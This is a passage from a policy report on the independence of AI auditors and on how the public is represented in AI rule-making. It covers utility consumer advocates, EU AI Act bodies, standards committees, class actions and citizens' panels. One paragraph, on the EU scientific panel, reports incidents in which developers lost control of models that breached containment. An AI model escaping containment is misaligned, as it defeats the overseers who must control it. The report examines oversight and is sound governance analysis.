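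The hope of a later job at the developer can sway an auditor's employees even if the audit firm has nothing to lose. Cooling-off periods, such as the 12-month ban that California dropped from AB 1405, address this but make auditors harder to recruit. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in those companies, often because they cannot sell yet. A cooling-off period solves that problem only if it lasts until they can sell.

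Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but only a partial one. METR disclosed the free credits, the restrictions and its own concerns, so readers know to treat its report with some caution. They still cannot tell which judgement calls METR would have made differently if it had not needed another invitation.

Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, none of these remedies checks whether an audit was accurate. A public body could ask a second team to re-examine part of one in every five AI audits. If each check cost $1 million, that would add an average of $200,000, or 5%, to the cost of a $4 million audit. The second team would need the same access as the first. If it used AI to help, it would preferably use a different model.

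## Who speaks for the public when AI rules are written?

An independent auditor can check an AI system only against rules that others have written. Companies can pay staff to help write those rules, while most of the people the rules are meant to protect do not know they are being written. Governments have tried to correct this imbalance with public-interest representatives, whose powers range from a seat on an advisory panel to the right to challenge a decision in court. American households have had such representatives in disputes over electricity prices since the 1970s, long enough for economists to measure the results.

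### Sharing the regulator's powers

In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators often get better results when they know a company well and can trust it to fix problems without being forced, but that the same closeness makes regulators easier to capture. The usual defences against capture, such as rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion, also make cooperation harder.

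Their solution, tripartism, adds a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and company. The group receives:

- all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate
- the same power as the regulator to take legal action against a violation.

These powers depend on one another. The group cannot tell that a settlement is weak without the information, and the other two can ignore its objections if it has no power to act.

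Suppose a company would gain £12 million if the regulator overlooked a violation, and winning over the regulator would cost £5 million. The company would make a profit of £7 million by capturing the regulator. If a public-interest group could sue over the same violation, the company would have to win over the group as well. If that cost another £4 million, the profit would fall to £3 million.

The group therefore makes capture more expensive, but the company can still capture both. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to who guards the guardians was competition. If other groups can expose a lenient representative and take its place, the company has to win them over too. If there are two groups and each costs £4 million to capture, the total cost rises to £13 million and capture is no longer profitable.

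*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that this underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence. For instance, a company may not have to pay to capture each group separately. If both groups rely on the same foundation, and the company can influence the foundation for £4 million, capture costs £9 million and is profitable again. Competition also requires a second group with its own experts, ready to take over the role. Diffuse stakeholders are unlikely to pay for one representative, let alone two.

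A group can do harm even if nobody has captured it. Suppose a developer reports a fault that costs its customers £1 million a month, and the regulator promises not to fine the developer if it fixes the fault within a month. The group might sue anyway, because it believes in punishment or because lawsuits attract donations. If the lawsuit leads another developer to hide a similar fault for a year, customers lose £12 million instead of £1 million.

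Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some forms of capture are desirable, meaning roughly leniency that also benefits the public. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. American water-pollution law offers a compromise: citizens can sue a polluter, but only after giving 60 days' notice, and only if the government isn't already pursuing the case diligently in court. But an informal promise like the one in the example would not block their suit.

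### State utility consumer advocates

Most American households can't choose who owns the wires that bring their electricity, so a state commission sets the price. In a rate case, the commission works out the utility's costs, adds a permitted return for its shareholders and divides the total among households, shops and factories. The utility brings lawyers and economists, but a household with a $100 monthly bill has no reason to hire its own.

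Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that 31 states created a consumer advocate in the 25 years from 1970. These independent offices argue for consumers before the utility commission and in court. Their structures vary. In Ohio, the attorney general appoints a nine-member board drawn from groups that represent workers, residential consumers and family farmers, and the board appoints and can dismiss the advocate. A charge on utilities pays for the office, and utilities generally pass such costs on to their customers.

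The charge deals with Olson's problem because nobody can free ride. If an office costs $6 million a year and the state has 3 million households, each household pays at most $2 a year, far less than it would cost to follow a single rate case.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) analysed rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed shareholders an average return 0.45 percentage points lower. This reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million a year, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other customers. Utilities in these states had fewer rate reviews, which fits the idea that they delayed requests for increases when they expected opposition. RMI, an energy nonprofit, cites a 2013 estimate that advocates saved the average household $42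 a year, or 3.6% of its electricity bill.

The study allowed for differences between states, including ones that could not be observed directly. But a new governor might create an advocate's office and appoint tougher commissioners in the same year, making it hard to tell which had lowered the returns.

Some of the benefit to households may also have come from other customers, since shops and factories pay a larger share of the total when households pay a smaller one. The lower return comes from shareholders, but customers may lose some of that gain too. In disputes over returns in 2026, utilities argued that lower profits could damage their credit ratings and so raise customers' costs, Utility Dive reported.

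Ontario's experience suggests what can happen without a funded advocate for households. According to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), organisations of large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation in the province's energy hearings. These customers were consumers too, but their interests conflicted with those of households over how to divide the bill.

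Even funded advocates can struggle to keep up. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe advocates' work spreading from formal rate cases to working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences. Each new forum gives the advocate another chance to be heard but requires more preparation, and the utility can usually afford to send more people.

### Citizens Utility Boards

A state advocate may hesitate to offend the politicians who control the appointment. A Citizens Utility Board (CUB), a nonprofit that represents residential customers in rate cases, avoids this by answering to customers who choose to join it. Wisconsin's legislature created the first CUB in 1979, Illinois followed in 1983, and Oregon's voters approved one in 1984. In Illinois and Oregon, members elect the CUB's directors and can vote them out, and members' contributions originally funded the organization.

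The founders knew that few customers would go looking for a CUB, so they planned to recruit them through leaflets in utilities' billing envelopes. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different consumer group, that California could not force a utility to carry the group's newsletter in its billing envelopes because doing so violated the company's freedom of speech.

The ruling made recruitment much more expensive. Suppose a CUB contacts 2 million households and 3% of them join for $10 each, which brings in $600,000. Leaflets in the utility's envelopes cost 5 cents each, or $100,000, leaving $500,000 for the CUB's work. If the CUB has to post its own letters at 50 cents each, it spends $1 million and loses $400,000.

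CUBs are therefore more independent of politicians than state advocates but less certain of their income. Good measurements of their separate effect on prices are hard to find.

### The UK's super-complaints

Utility advocates specialise in one industry and take part in cases that others have started. In the UK, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets certain consumer bodies start a case about almost any market. If one of them submits a "super-complaint" that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers, the competition authority must publish a response within 90 days, saying whether it will act and why.

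A government minister designates the bodies and can withdraw the designation. They include Which?, which gets most of its income from subscriptions and other commercial sources, and Citizens Advice, which relies heavily on public grants. Neither the regulator nor the companies they complain about can dismiss these bodies.

In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones in five markets, including mobile phones, mortgages and home insurance. It put the total cost at about £4.1 billion a year. From January 2022 the financial regulator banned insurers from quoting existing home and motor customers a higher price than new ones. The regulator might have acted anyway, but the complaint forced the authorities to take a public position.

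Regulators can still reject a super-complaint, as the competition authority did in 2009 when CAMRA, a beer drinkers' organisation, complained about pubs that had to buy their beer from their landlords. A super-complaint guarantees an answer but not a remedy. The FRONTIER Act would not guarantee even an answer to members of the public who report an AI incident.

### The EU's advisory forum

The EU's AI Act created two bodies to advise the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. One, the advisory forum, is meant to represent the people and companies the Act affects. Under the Act's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints members for two years, extendable to four, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The article contains neither a budget nor a procedure for dismissing members.

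The forum may prepare opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The article gives the forum no right to raise subjects on its own initiative. However, the Commission must consult the forum when requesting new technical standards or drafting its own substitutes for them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

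In June 2026 the Commission chose 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 registered non-profits among them, or 21%. ECNL, a civil-society group with a staff member on the forum, thinks this is too few. The count is only a rough guide to how many members speak for the public, because trade associations are often non-profits and a university researcher with no commercial interest might not be counted.

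ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the forum did not exist while officials prepared changes to the Act and guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems. A representative who arrives after such decisions can comment on how to apply them but has little chance of changing them.

The forum first met on 19 June. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office presented topics it wanted advice on, and small groups of members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* mentions no formal opinion, so it is too early to say whether the forum's advice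 changes anything.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel has more power than the forum, but its members speak only for themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the European Commission appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must act in the public interest, publish their interests and have no job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. It has no general power to dismiss one for unwelcome advice, but it can decline to renew the appointment.

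The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", for instance if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. An alert needs 31 votes when all 60 places on the panel are filled. The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks but can close it without taking action. If the panel needs information from a developer, at least 20 members must support the request, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

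Experts can prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends a month investigating an ignored risk does so unpaid. This payment rule makes it more likely that the panel will mostly work on subjects the AI Office has chosen.

The members include Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has taken part in OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators. The rule on contracts applies to the expert's own relationship with a provider. Banning everyone whose organisation works with developers would exclude many of the people who know the models best. But experts in this position may, as METR did, value future access to a company even if it doesn't pay them.

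The panel has already had some practical influence. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say when their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The AI Office wanted the panel's help in this case, so how much the panel could do against the office's wishes remains untested.

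### Civil society in the AI standards committee

The AI Act leaves many details to technical standards. For example, it requires developers to limit bias in high-risk systems but does not specify exactly how. Once the Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it has met the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

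EU law guarantees a place in standard-setting to four organisations: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. Nadesan's finding that civil society had no mechanism to take part was therefore too strong. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the four organisations have the same rights as other experts in the working groups that draft the standards. They can read working documents and submit formal opinions on drafts. SBS also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

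None of the four has a vote. National delegations vote on the final drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of the national bodies that instruct those delegations. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), one experienced participant describes seeing people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager. The source is anonymous, but the membership rules do allow this.

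Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other websites to identify 143 members of the committee. It counted 78 from companies or consultancies (55%), 23 from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

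Neither figure is conclusive. The Commission has put the committee's membership at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, Corporate Europe Observatory would have missed 57 members, and industry's share would be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 worked for companies or consultancies, to 68%, if all of them did. The questionnaire may also have missed people, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. Neither the Commission nor the public can easily check, because the committee's list of members does not show their employers.

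A headcount also doesn't show how much time each member can spend. There is no published count of staff hours, but an officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. EU grants for ETUC's work on standards in every field, from machinery to AI, average €366,000 a year. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, that pays for fewer than four people. ANEC, which receives €1.37 million, needed extra money from a foundation to set up a task force of nine consumer experts on AI.

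Recent attempts to speed up the work may have increased the advantage of participants with more time. The standards were late, so in October 2025 the standards bodies allowed publication without a final vote if an earlier vote was favourable, and asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Skipping the final vote removes one of the stages at which the four organisations can comment, and people who could not attend regularly before are unlikely to join the drafting groups.

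The committee has nevertheless resisted some industry proposals. Large technology companies wanted it to adopt an international standard on managing AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the definition of risk used in such standards would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Committee members objected, and the Commission concluded that the standard did not fit the AI Act. The objectors did not need to outvote the companies, because the Commission could refuse to recognise the result.

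### What participants in 80 AI projects could decide

Developers can also consult affected people directly. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 research papers that used participatory methods to design an AI system. It classifies each project by why it involved people, whom it chose, how it involved them and what they could influence. It also draws on interviews with 12 researchers who had worked on such projects.

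| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers consulted the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |

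In a typical project of this kind, a bank might ask loan applicants how its system should explain a refusal, but not which facts it should use or how cautious it should be. The applicants' advice could make the refusal letter clearer without changing who gets a loan.

The interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time and money, along with targets set by managers. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours in practice, and argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true if it improves the project. But *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can use participation to legitimise decisions without giving up any power over them. Two hours of consultation could then leave participants worse off than none, because critics would find the system harder to challenge.

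The review covers published research, not commercial products in general. The zero in the table partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since a project that rejected AI would be unlikely to appear as an AI project. The number of projects in which participants had any say over the model, eight, is more informative. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which later set out to map participatory AI, includes a project only if participants' input can affect a decision at some point.

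### Which powers bring influence?

The representatives described above hold quite different combinations of powers.

| Representative | Seat | Vote on the rules | Budget | Access to documents | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State utility advocate | Party to rate cases | No | Usually public money or a charge on utilities | Can demand the utility's evidence | Can appeal to a court |
| Citizens Utility Board | Party to rate cases | No | Mainly members' contributions, as first designed | Can demand the utility's evidence | Can appeal to a court |
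| UK super-complainant | No | No | Its own | No special access | Regulator must answer within 90 days |
| EU advisory forum | Yes | No | None in Article 67 | None in Article 67 | None, but the Commission must consult it on standards |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | No | Fees for requested tasks | Through the AI Office | AI Office must consider its alerts |
| Four organisations in AI standards | Yes | No | EU grants | Working documents | None over the content of a standard |

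Only the state utility advocates have a measured effect on outcomes, although they have no vote. They have a secure budget, the right to see the utility's figures and the right to challenge the commission's decision in court. A commission that ignores an advocate's evidence risks losing on appeal. Nobody has tested these powers separately, so the lower returns are evidence only for the combination, much as in the Gujarat experiment.

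Some evidence suggests that a seat without money or information is a weak form of representation. Households in Ontario could in principle have taken part in hearings, but larger customers had the money to do so. A non-profit's expert in JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents took nine months.

A vote may also achieve less than it appears to. The civil-society and worker members of California's abandoned commission could have been outvoted five to two on every decision. A right to sue does not depend on having a majority. Martin Vogel, for example, won his case against VG Wort without needing its publishers' votes.

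European consumer organisations have some standing of this kind over AI. Under a 2020 directive that legislators extended to cover the AI Act, organisations designated by member states can sue companies whose breaches of the Act harm consumers. That power helps enforce the rules but gives the organisations no say in writing them. If ANEC thinks an approved standard is too weak, it cannot lodge a formal objection and has to persuade the European Parliament or a member state to lodge one.

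## How can people hold a representative to account if they never joined it?

A songwriter who belongs to PRS and dislikes how it divides its money can vote, complain or leave. Someone whose loan application an AI system rejected has none of these options with the EU's advisory forum or the consumer organisation that comments on AI standards, because they never joined either body. They have probably heard of neither. Copyright law, class actions and consumer law each have a way for one body to act for people who never signed up, and the failures of each show what those people need.

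### What makes someone a representative?

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the standard account in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, she described two formal features of representation. Authorisation is how a representative gains the position, such as by election or appointment. Accountability is the ability of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Neither shows that the representative does the job well, which Pitkin thought also requires acting in people's interest and responding to what they want.

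Members of a customers' association authorise it by joining and hold it to account by voting. When people have never heard of the body that speaks for them, someone else does both on their behalf. The European Commission, for example, appoints the advisory forum's members and decides whether to reappoint them, so the forum answers to the Commission. Voters can influence the Commission only very indirectly.

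Another political theorist, Jane Mansbridge, points out that when people cannot watch a representative closely, it may be more efficient to select one who already shares their aims and then ask for explanations than to rely on punishment to keep one faithful. This approach suits passive people better, but somebody still has to make the selection and notice if the representative's aims change.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) focuses on the claims that representatives make. When a campaigner says "I speak for people who use chatbots", the campaigner is also claiming that those people are a group with a shared interest. An audience can accept this claim, reject it or challenge the speaker by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" At the 2005 British election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply concerned about immigration, but the result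 did not support that portrayal.

This theory allows for unelected representatives, so it is useful for thinking about consumer groups and campaigners. But Wilker notes that the audience for a claim to represent people can be political decision-makers rather than the people represented. For example, a group might tell officials that consumers want shorter warnings on AI products. The claim succeeds if the officials believe it and invite the group back, even if no consumer has heard it.

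Saward's test of legitimacy requires more than success with an audience. The appropriate constituency must show enough acceptance of a claim to represent them, under reasonable conditions of judgement, and Saward holds in *Making Representations* that constituents, not theorists, decide whether to accept it. People who are unaware of a claim have neither accepted nor rejected it, so their silence cannot count as acceptance. The philosopher Wendy Salkin offers a possible solution. One of her conditions for treating someone as a group's spokesperson is that the group has authorised that person or would do so. Researchers can investigate whether people would authorise a representative by informing a sample of them and asking.

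### Licences that bind people who never signed

A broadcaster that wants to put its old programmes online may need permission from thousands of writers and performers, many of whom it cannot find. With an extended collective licence, a society that represents some of them can license everyone's work, including the work of people who never gave it a mandate. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets member states allow this where individual licensing is too onerous to be likely. It sets four conditions:

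- The society's mandates make it "sufficiently representative" of rightholders in that field.
- Members and non-members receive equal treatment.
- Non-members can withdraw their works easily and at any time.
- The society or the state publicises the licence a reasonable time before anyone uses the works.

These conditions followed a failure in France. A 2012 law let the society SOFIA license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book's entry in a database. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The copyright directive precludes national legislation authorising the digital reproduction* (2016), nothing showed that the law ensured authors were "actually and individually informed". Some might not know about the plan, so their failure to object was not consent.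 The Court also criticised the requirement that authors who wanted to withdraw later either get their publisher's agreement or prove that they alone held the rights.

The 2019 directive made withdrawal easier but does not require publicity to reach each rightholder individually. Legislators therefore made these licences lawful without ensuring that authors know about them.

The European Commission's *Report on the use of collective licensing mechanisms with an extended effect* (2021) found such schemes in 14 member states. Rightholders rarely opted out, and non-members seldom claimed their money. This could mean that they were content with the schemes or that they didn't know about them. Only France appeared to have specific rules on publicity, and societies in the other countries mostly relied on their own websites.

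The other conditions are also weaker than they sound. A society can count as representative without having mandates from most rightholders in its field, and usually only one society operates in each field. Equal treatment gives non-members the same licence terms as members, and Article 7 of the 2014 directive gives them information and a complaints procedure. But they have no vote on how the society divides the money.

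In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry proposed using an extended licence to let developers train AI models on copyrighted works, the first proposal of its kind according to Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL for AI training*. The European Writers' Council complained in *SPAIN* (2025) that the draft gave authors ten working days to opt out. It also reported a survey sent to more than 9,000 writers. About 800 replied, and about half of those would refuse to license their work for AI training even if paid.

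Writers who objected were probably more likely to reply. But if only a third of the 9,000 would refuse, and one in ten of those noticed the proposal in time, 300 would opt out and the licence would cover 2,700 people who would have said no. The ministry dropped the decree in January 2025, which the International Publishers Association's *Madrid withdraws the royal decree on AI licenses* attributes to a lack of consensus in the cultural sector. Organised writers had objected during the consultation, so nobody had to rely on the scheme's opt-out.

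### What a judge does for absent members of a class

In a US class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the outcome usually binds all who do not opt out. Under Rule 23 of the federal rules, a judge must find that the named plaintiffs will "fairly and adequately protect" the class. The judge also appoints the lawyers, orders the best practicable notice to class members, including individual notice to those the parties can find with reasonable effort, and decides whether to approve a settlement.

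In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement with asbestos companies because the class was not adequately represented. The class included people who were already ill and people who had been exposed but were still healthy, some of whom might not have known about their exposure. The first group wanted generous payments immediately, while the second needed the fund to last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain for both. Courts can address such conflicts by dividing the class into subclasses, each with its own lawyers.

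The lawyers' interests can also differ from those of the class. Suppose the lawyers have done $1 million of work and will receive 25% of whatever they recover. The company offers $20 million. A trial would cost the lawyers another $4 million and has an even chance of winning $60 million.

| | Accept the offer | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected recovery | $20 million | $30 million |
| Left for the class | $15 million | $22.5 million |
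| Lawyers' fee | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Lawyers' costs | $1 million | $5 million |
| Lawyers' profit | $4 million | $2.5 million |

The class would gain $7.5 million on average from a trial, but the lawyers would lose $1.5 million. The judge is supposed to catch a settlement that is too low. But the lawyers for both sides defend the deal at the hearing, so the judge depends on class members to point out its faults.

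Very few people opt out of class-action settlements or object to them. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, covered 149 settlements. On average, 0.0003% of people opted out and 0.01% objected, according to Ballard Spahr (2019), a law firm's summary of the study. In a separate online experiment, fewer than half of participants understood that an email about a settlement concerned a class action or refund, and about 40% understood what they had to do to get their money. The participants were not a random sample of the public, but the result is a reason not to treat silence as approval.

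### Unclaimed settlement money

Class actions have a problem similar to unmatched royalties. Companies often do not know which customers they harmed or by how much, so the settlement pays only those who file a claim. Carlton Fields' *Take Notice* reports that among the FTC's cases, the median share of recipients who claimed was 9% and the weighted average was 4%, which suggests that people claimed less often in the largest cases.

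If a company agrees to pay two million customers $10 each and 4% of them claim, it pays out $800,000 of a possible $20 million. Depending on the settlement, the rest might go to the people who claimed, to a charity or back to the company. If it goes back to the company and the judge sets the lawyers' fee at 25% of the full $20 million, the lawyers receive $5 million, more than six times as much as their clients.

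Public Citizen, a consumer group, sensibly concludes from the FTC's data that settlements should pay people without a claim form whenever possible, because few people file claims but most cash a cheque that arrives in the post. If three-quarters of the two million customers cashed their cheques, they would receive $15 million instead of $800,000. A bank can pay this way because it knows which customers it overcharged, but an AI developer that has no record of the people its system affected cannot. In the FTC's own refund programmes, which are separate from class actions, most court orders send leftover money to the US Treasury (FTC, 2024), which keeps any company or lawyer from profiting by failing to find the people owed it.

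The settlement over Anthropic's use of pirated books drew a much better response. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books. The size of the payment must have helped, although the FTC found no link between typical payments and claims rates in its sample. The settlement also had a searchable list of books, and many claimants were businesses or professionals with an interest in checking it.

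The 91% is a share of books, so the share of authors who acted could be different. An author and a publisher may both have a claim to the same book, and those who disagree about the split have 60 days to submit evidence, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Some class members objected. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected complaints that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high.

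### Organisations that a state allows to sue

The 2020 Representative Actions Directive, which lets European consumer organisations sue over breaches of the AI Act, relies less on private lawyers. Member states designate "qualified entities", which can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or award compensation. To sue in another member state, an entity must be non-profit, have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months, and publish its sources of funding. It must also be independent of anyone, other than consumers, with an economic interest in the case.

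The directive has specific rules on funding because a lawsuit over small losses needs a funder, whose interests may differ from those of consumers. A rival AI developer might pay for a case and use consumers to damage a competitor, while a commercial funder might press for a quick, cheap settlement. The directive bars funding by a competitor of the defendant or by anyone who depends on the defendant. A court can require an entity to refuse or change its funding and, if necessary, deny that entity the right to sue.

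This is closer to Mansbridge's idea of selection than to accountability by punishment, since the state chooses organisations whose purpose already matches consumers' interests. The state must check at least every five years that they still qualify. But the directive gives a company the right to question whether the entity suing it meets the criteria, and gives consumers no equivalent right. Companies will therefore challenge an entity that sues aggressively, while one that never sues may go unchallenged.

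A good representative can still fail if people have to sign up. In 2007 the British consumer organisation Which? sued JJB Sports over price-fixing of replica football shirts, using a law that covered only people who joined the case. About 130 did, a tiny fraction of the buyers. In 2015 the UK began to allow opt-out claims in competition cases. The EU directive lets each member state choose between opting in and opting out when an entity seeks compensation, though people who live in another member state must always opt in. When an entity only asks a court to stop an unlawful practice, nobody has to sign up or prove a loss. Such an order would often help people affected by an AI system more than a refund would, because it also protects those who do not know the system has assessed them.

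### Why taking part is not enough

Companies and governments often respond to these problems by inviting more people to take part. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public also needs the power to contest decisions collectively. In 2023 Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. In such exercises, the company usually decides who takes part, what they discuss and whether to follow their advice. Participants who think the company ignored their advice have nowhere to take a complaint.

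Voting may also fail small groups, because a serious threat to them may not interest the majority. If a chatbot works badly in a language that 1% of its users speak, the other 99% may prefer the developer to spend its money elsewhere. Speakers of that language could use a right to challenge the decision without first winning the majority's support.

Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for this kind of power. Any group that meets objective criteria, not just those a company invites, needs formal ways to organise and challenge decisions. Power has to be divided among several bodies that are independent enough to check one another. And the public needs information that AI companies do not control, for example from published audits, public incident reports and something like freedom-of-information requests to companies.

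Their example of effective contestation is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Complaints, a social media campaign and press coverage that began with a whistleblower drew attention to it. A class action, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission helped expose its errors and illegality. Several of these bodies could act even if another failed, but the number of attempts needed shows how hard the scheme was to stop.

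One of their proposals deals directly with a captured intermediary. Suppose a data cooperative negotiates with AI developers over its members' data, and a developer breaks a contract limiting what it may do. If the cooperative's managers do nothing, Cohen and Suzor suggest that the people whose data is at stake should be able to bring the claim themselves. As with tripartism, winning over one body would no longer be enough to escape enforcement.

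But courts can enforce only limits that already exist. Cohen and Suzor note that many AI harms give people no clear legal basis for a claim, and that the need to assess each person's damages separately can block a collective case. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users partly for this reason. Cohen and Suzor conclude that the public must also be able to contest the rules themselves.

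The argument is mainly theoretical, and Cohen and Suzor call for experiments to test it. The measured success of American utility advocates, who can demand information and appeal to a court, offers it some support. A harder problem is that contestation favours people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that technology companies listen more to groups that represent major sources of revenue. Giving every group the right to object could therefore increase business associations' influence more than loan applicants'.

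### Asking people chosen by lot

A randomly selected panel can include people who would never have organised or volunteered to represent anyone. Organisers invite people by lottery, usually adjust the selection for characteristics such as age and sex, and give the panel time to question experts before it makes recommendations. The panel can then check a representative's claims about what the public wants. If a consumer group has accepted a weak safety standard, a panel that hears the same evidence can say whether it would have agreed.

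British Columbia used this method in 2004 to examine its electoral system. Elected politicians had a conflict of interest, since a new system might cost them their seats. Its Citizens' Assembly had 160 randomly selected members, including a man and a woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts. After months of study and public hearings, they voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation called the single transferable vote.

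The government put the proposal to a referendum in May 2005. It won 57.7% of the vote, short of the 60% threshold the government had set, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. The assembly had shown that ordinary citizens could reach a clear position on a technical question, and it had a guaranteed route to a public vote, which most panels lack. But it could not require the government to act when a majority of voters agreed with it.

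Panels on data and AI have usually had less power. *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (Hintz, 2025) draws on research into such panels in the UK. Non-experts could discuss the subject in enough depth to make recommendations, and some of these directly affected policy. But the panels rarely had the power to make decisions, and organisers had a lot of freedom to frame the discussion and steer it towards a particular goal, such as acceptance of data use.

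Random selection can also produce an unrepresentative panel. A random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, though only a 0.6% chance of missing a group that makes up 5%. And many people decline the invitation. Suppose a quarter of the public distrusts AI, and 8% of them agree to take part, compared with 4% of everyone else. People who distrust AI would then make up 40% of the volunteers. Organisers can correct for this only if they ask about attitudes before choosing the panel.

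### What works when most people stay passive

These devices differ in how well they guard against capture by the company, by large members or funders, and by staff, and in how much the people represented have to do.

| Device | The company | Large members or funders | Staff or lawyers | What ordinary people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended licence | Little protection if the society accepts a low fee | Equal licence terms, but members choose how to divide the money | Little protection beyond the complaints procedure | Notice the licence and opt out |
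| Class action | Judge reviews the settlement | Subclasses can have separate lawyers | Judge reviews fees | File a claim, unless payment is automatic |
| Qualified entity | Must be independent of the defendant | Court can reject a funder | State checks the entity every five years | Nothing for an order to stop; sometimes sign up for compensation |
| Right to contest | Other groups can still act | Smaller groups can challenge larger ones | People can sue if the staff will not | A few must organise |
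| Citizens' panel | Company cannot choose members unless it runs the panel | Size does not buy extra seats | Panel can reject the staff's position, but organisers may steer it | Only those selected take part |

Opt-outs are the weakest protection for passive people, because they help only those who notice. Automatic payments and orders to stop a practice are the strongest, because they reach people who have done nothing. Panels fall in between, since they need only 100 people to pay attention rather than two million, but someone else has to act on the panel's recommendations.

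A right to object can work with even fewer people if one valid objection is enough to make a judge review the matter. Soulier and Doke were only two people, but their case changed the law for every author whose out-of-print book SOFIA might have licensed. If a rule instead required 10% of a class of two million to object, it would almost never protect anyone, because it would need 200,000 objectors and the average objection rate of 0.01% would produce only 200.

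But a company or class lawyer may also be able to win over a few people cheaply. Some objectors to American class action settlements used to threaten long appeals, then withdraw in return for a private payment that did nothing for the rest of the class. Since December 2018, Rule 23 has required a court to approve any payment for dropping an objection.

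## Which safeguards carry over to AI bodies, and what does each cost?

Courts and randomly selected panels can help people who never joined the body that speaks for them, but collecting societies have mostly relied on ordinary rules about money, votes, reports and deadlines. Some of these rules would suit an AI auditor or a public-interest representative, some would do little, and at least one would make matters worse.

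### Where the comparison breaks down

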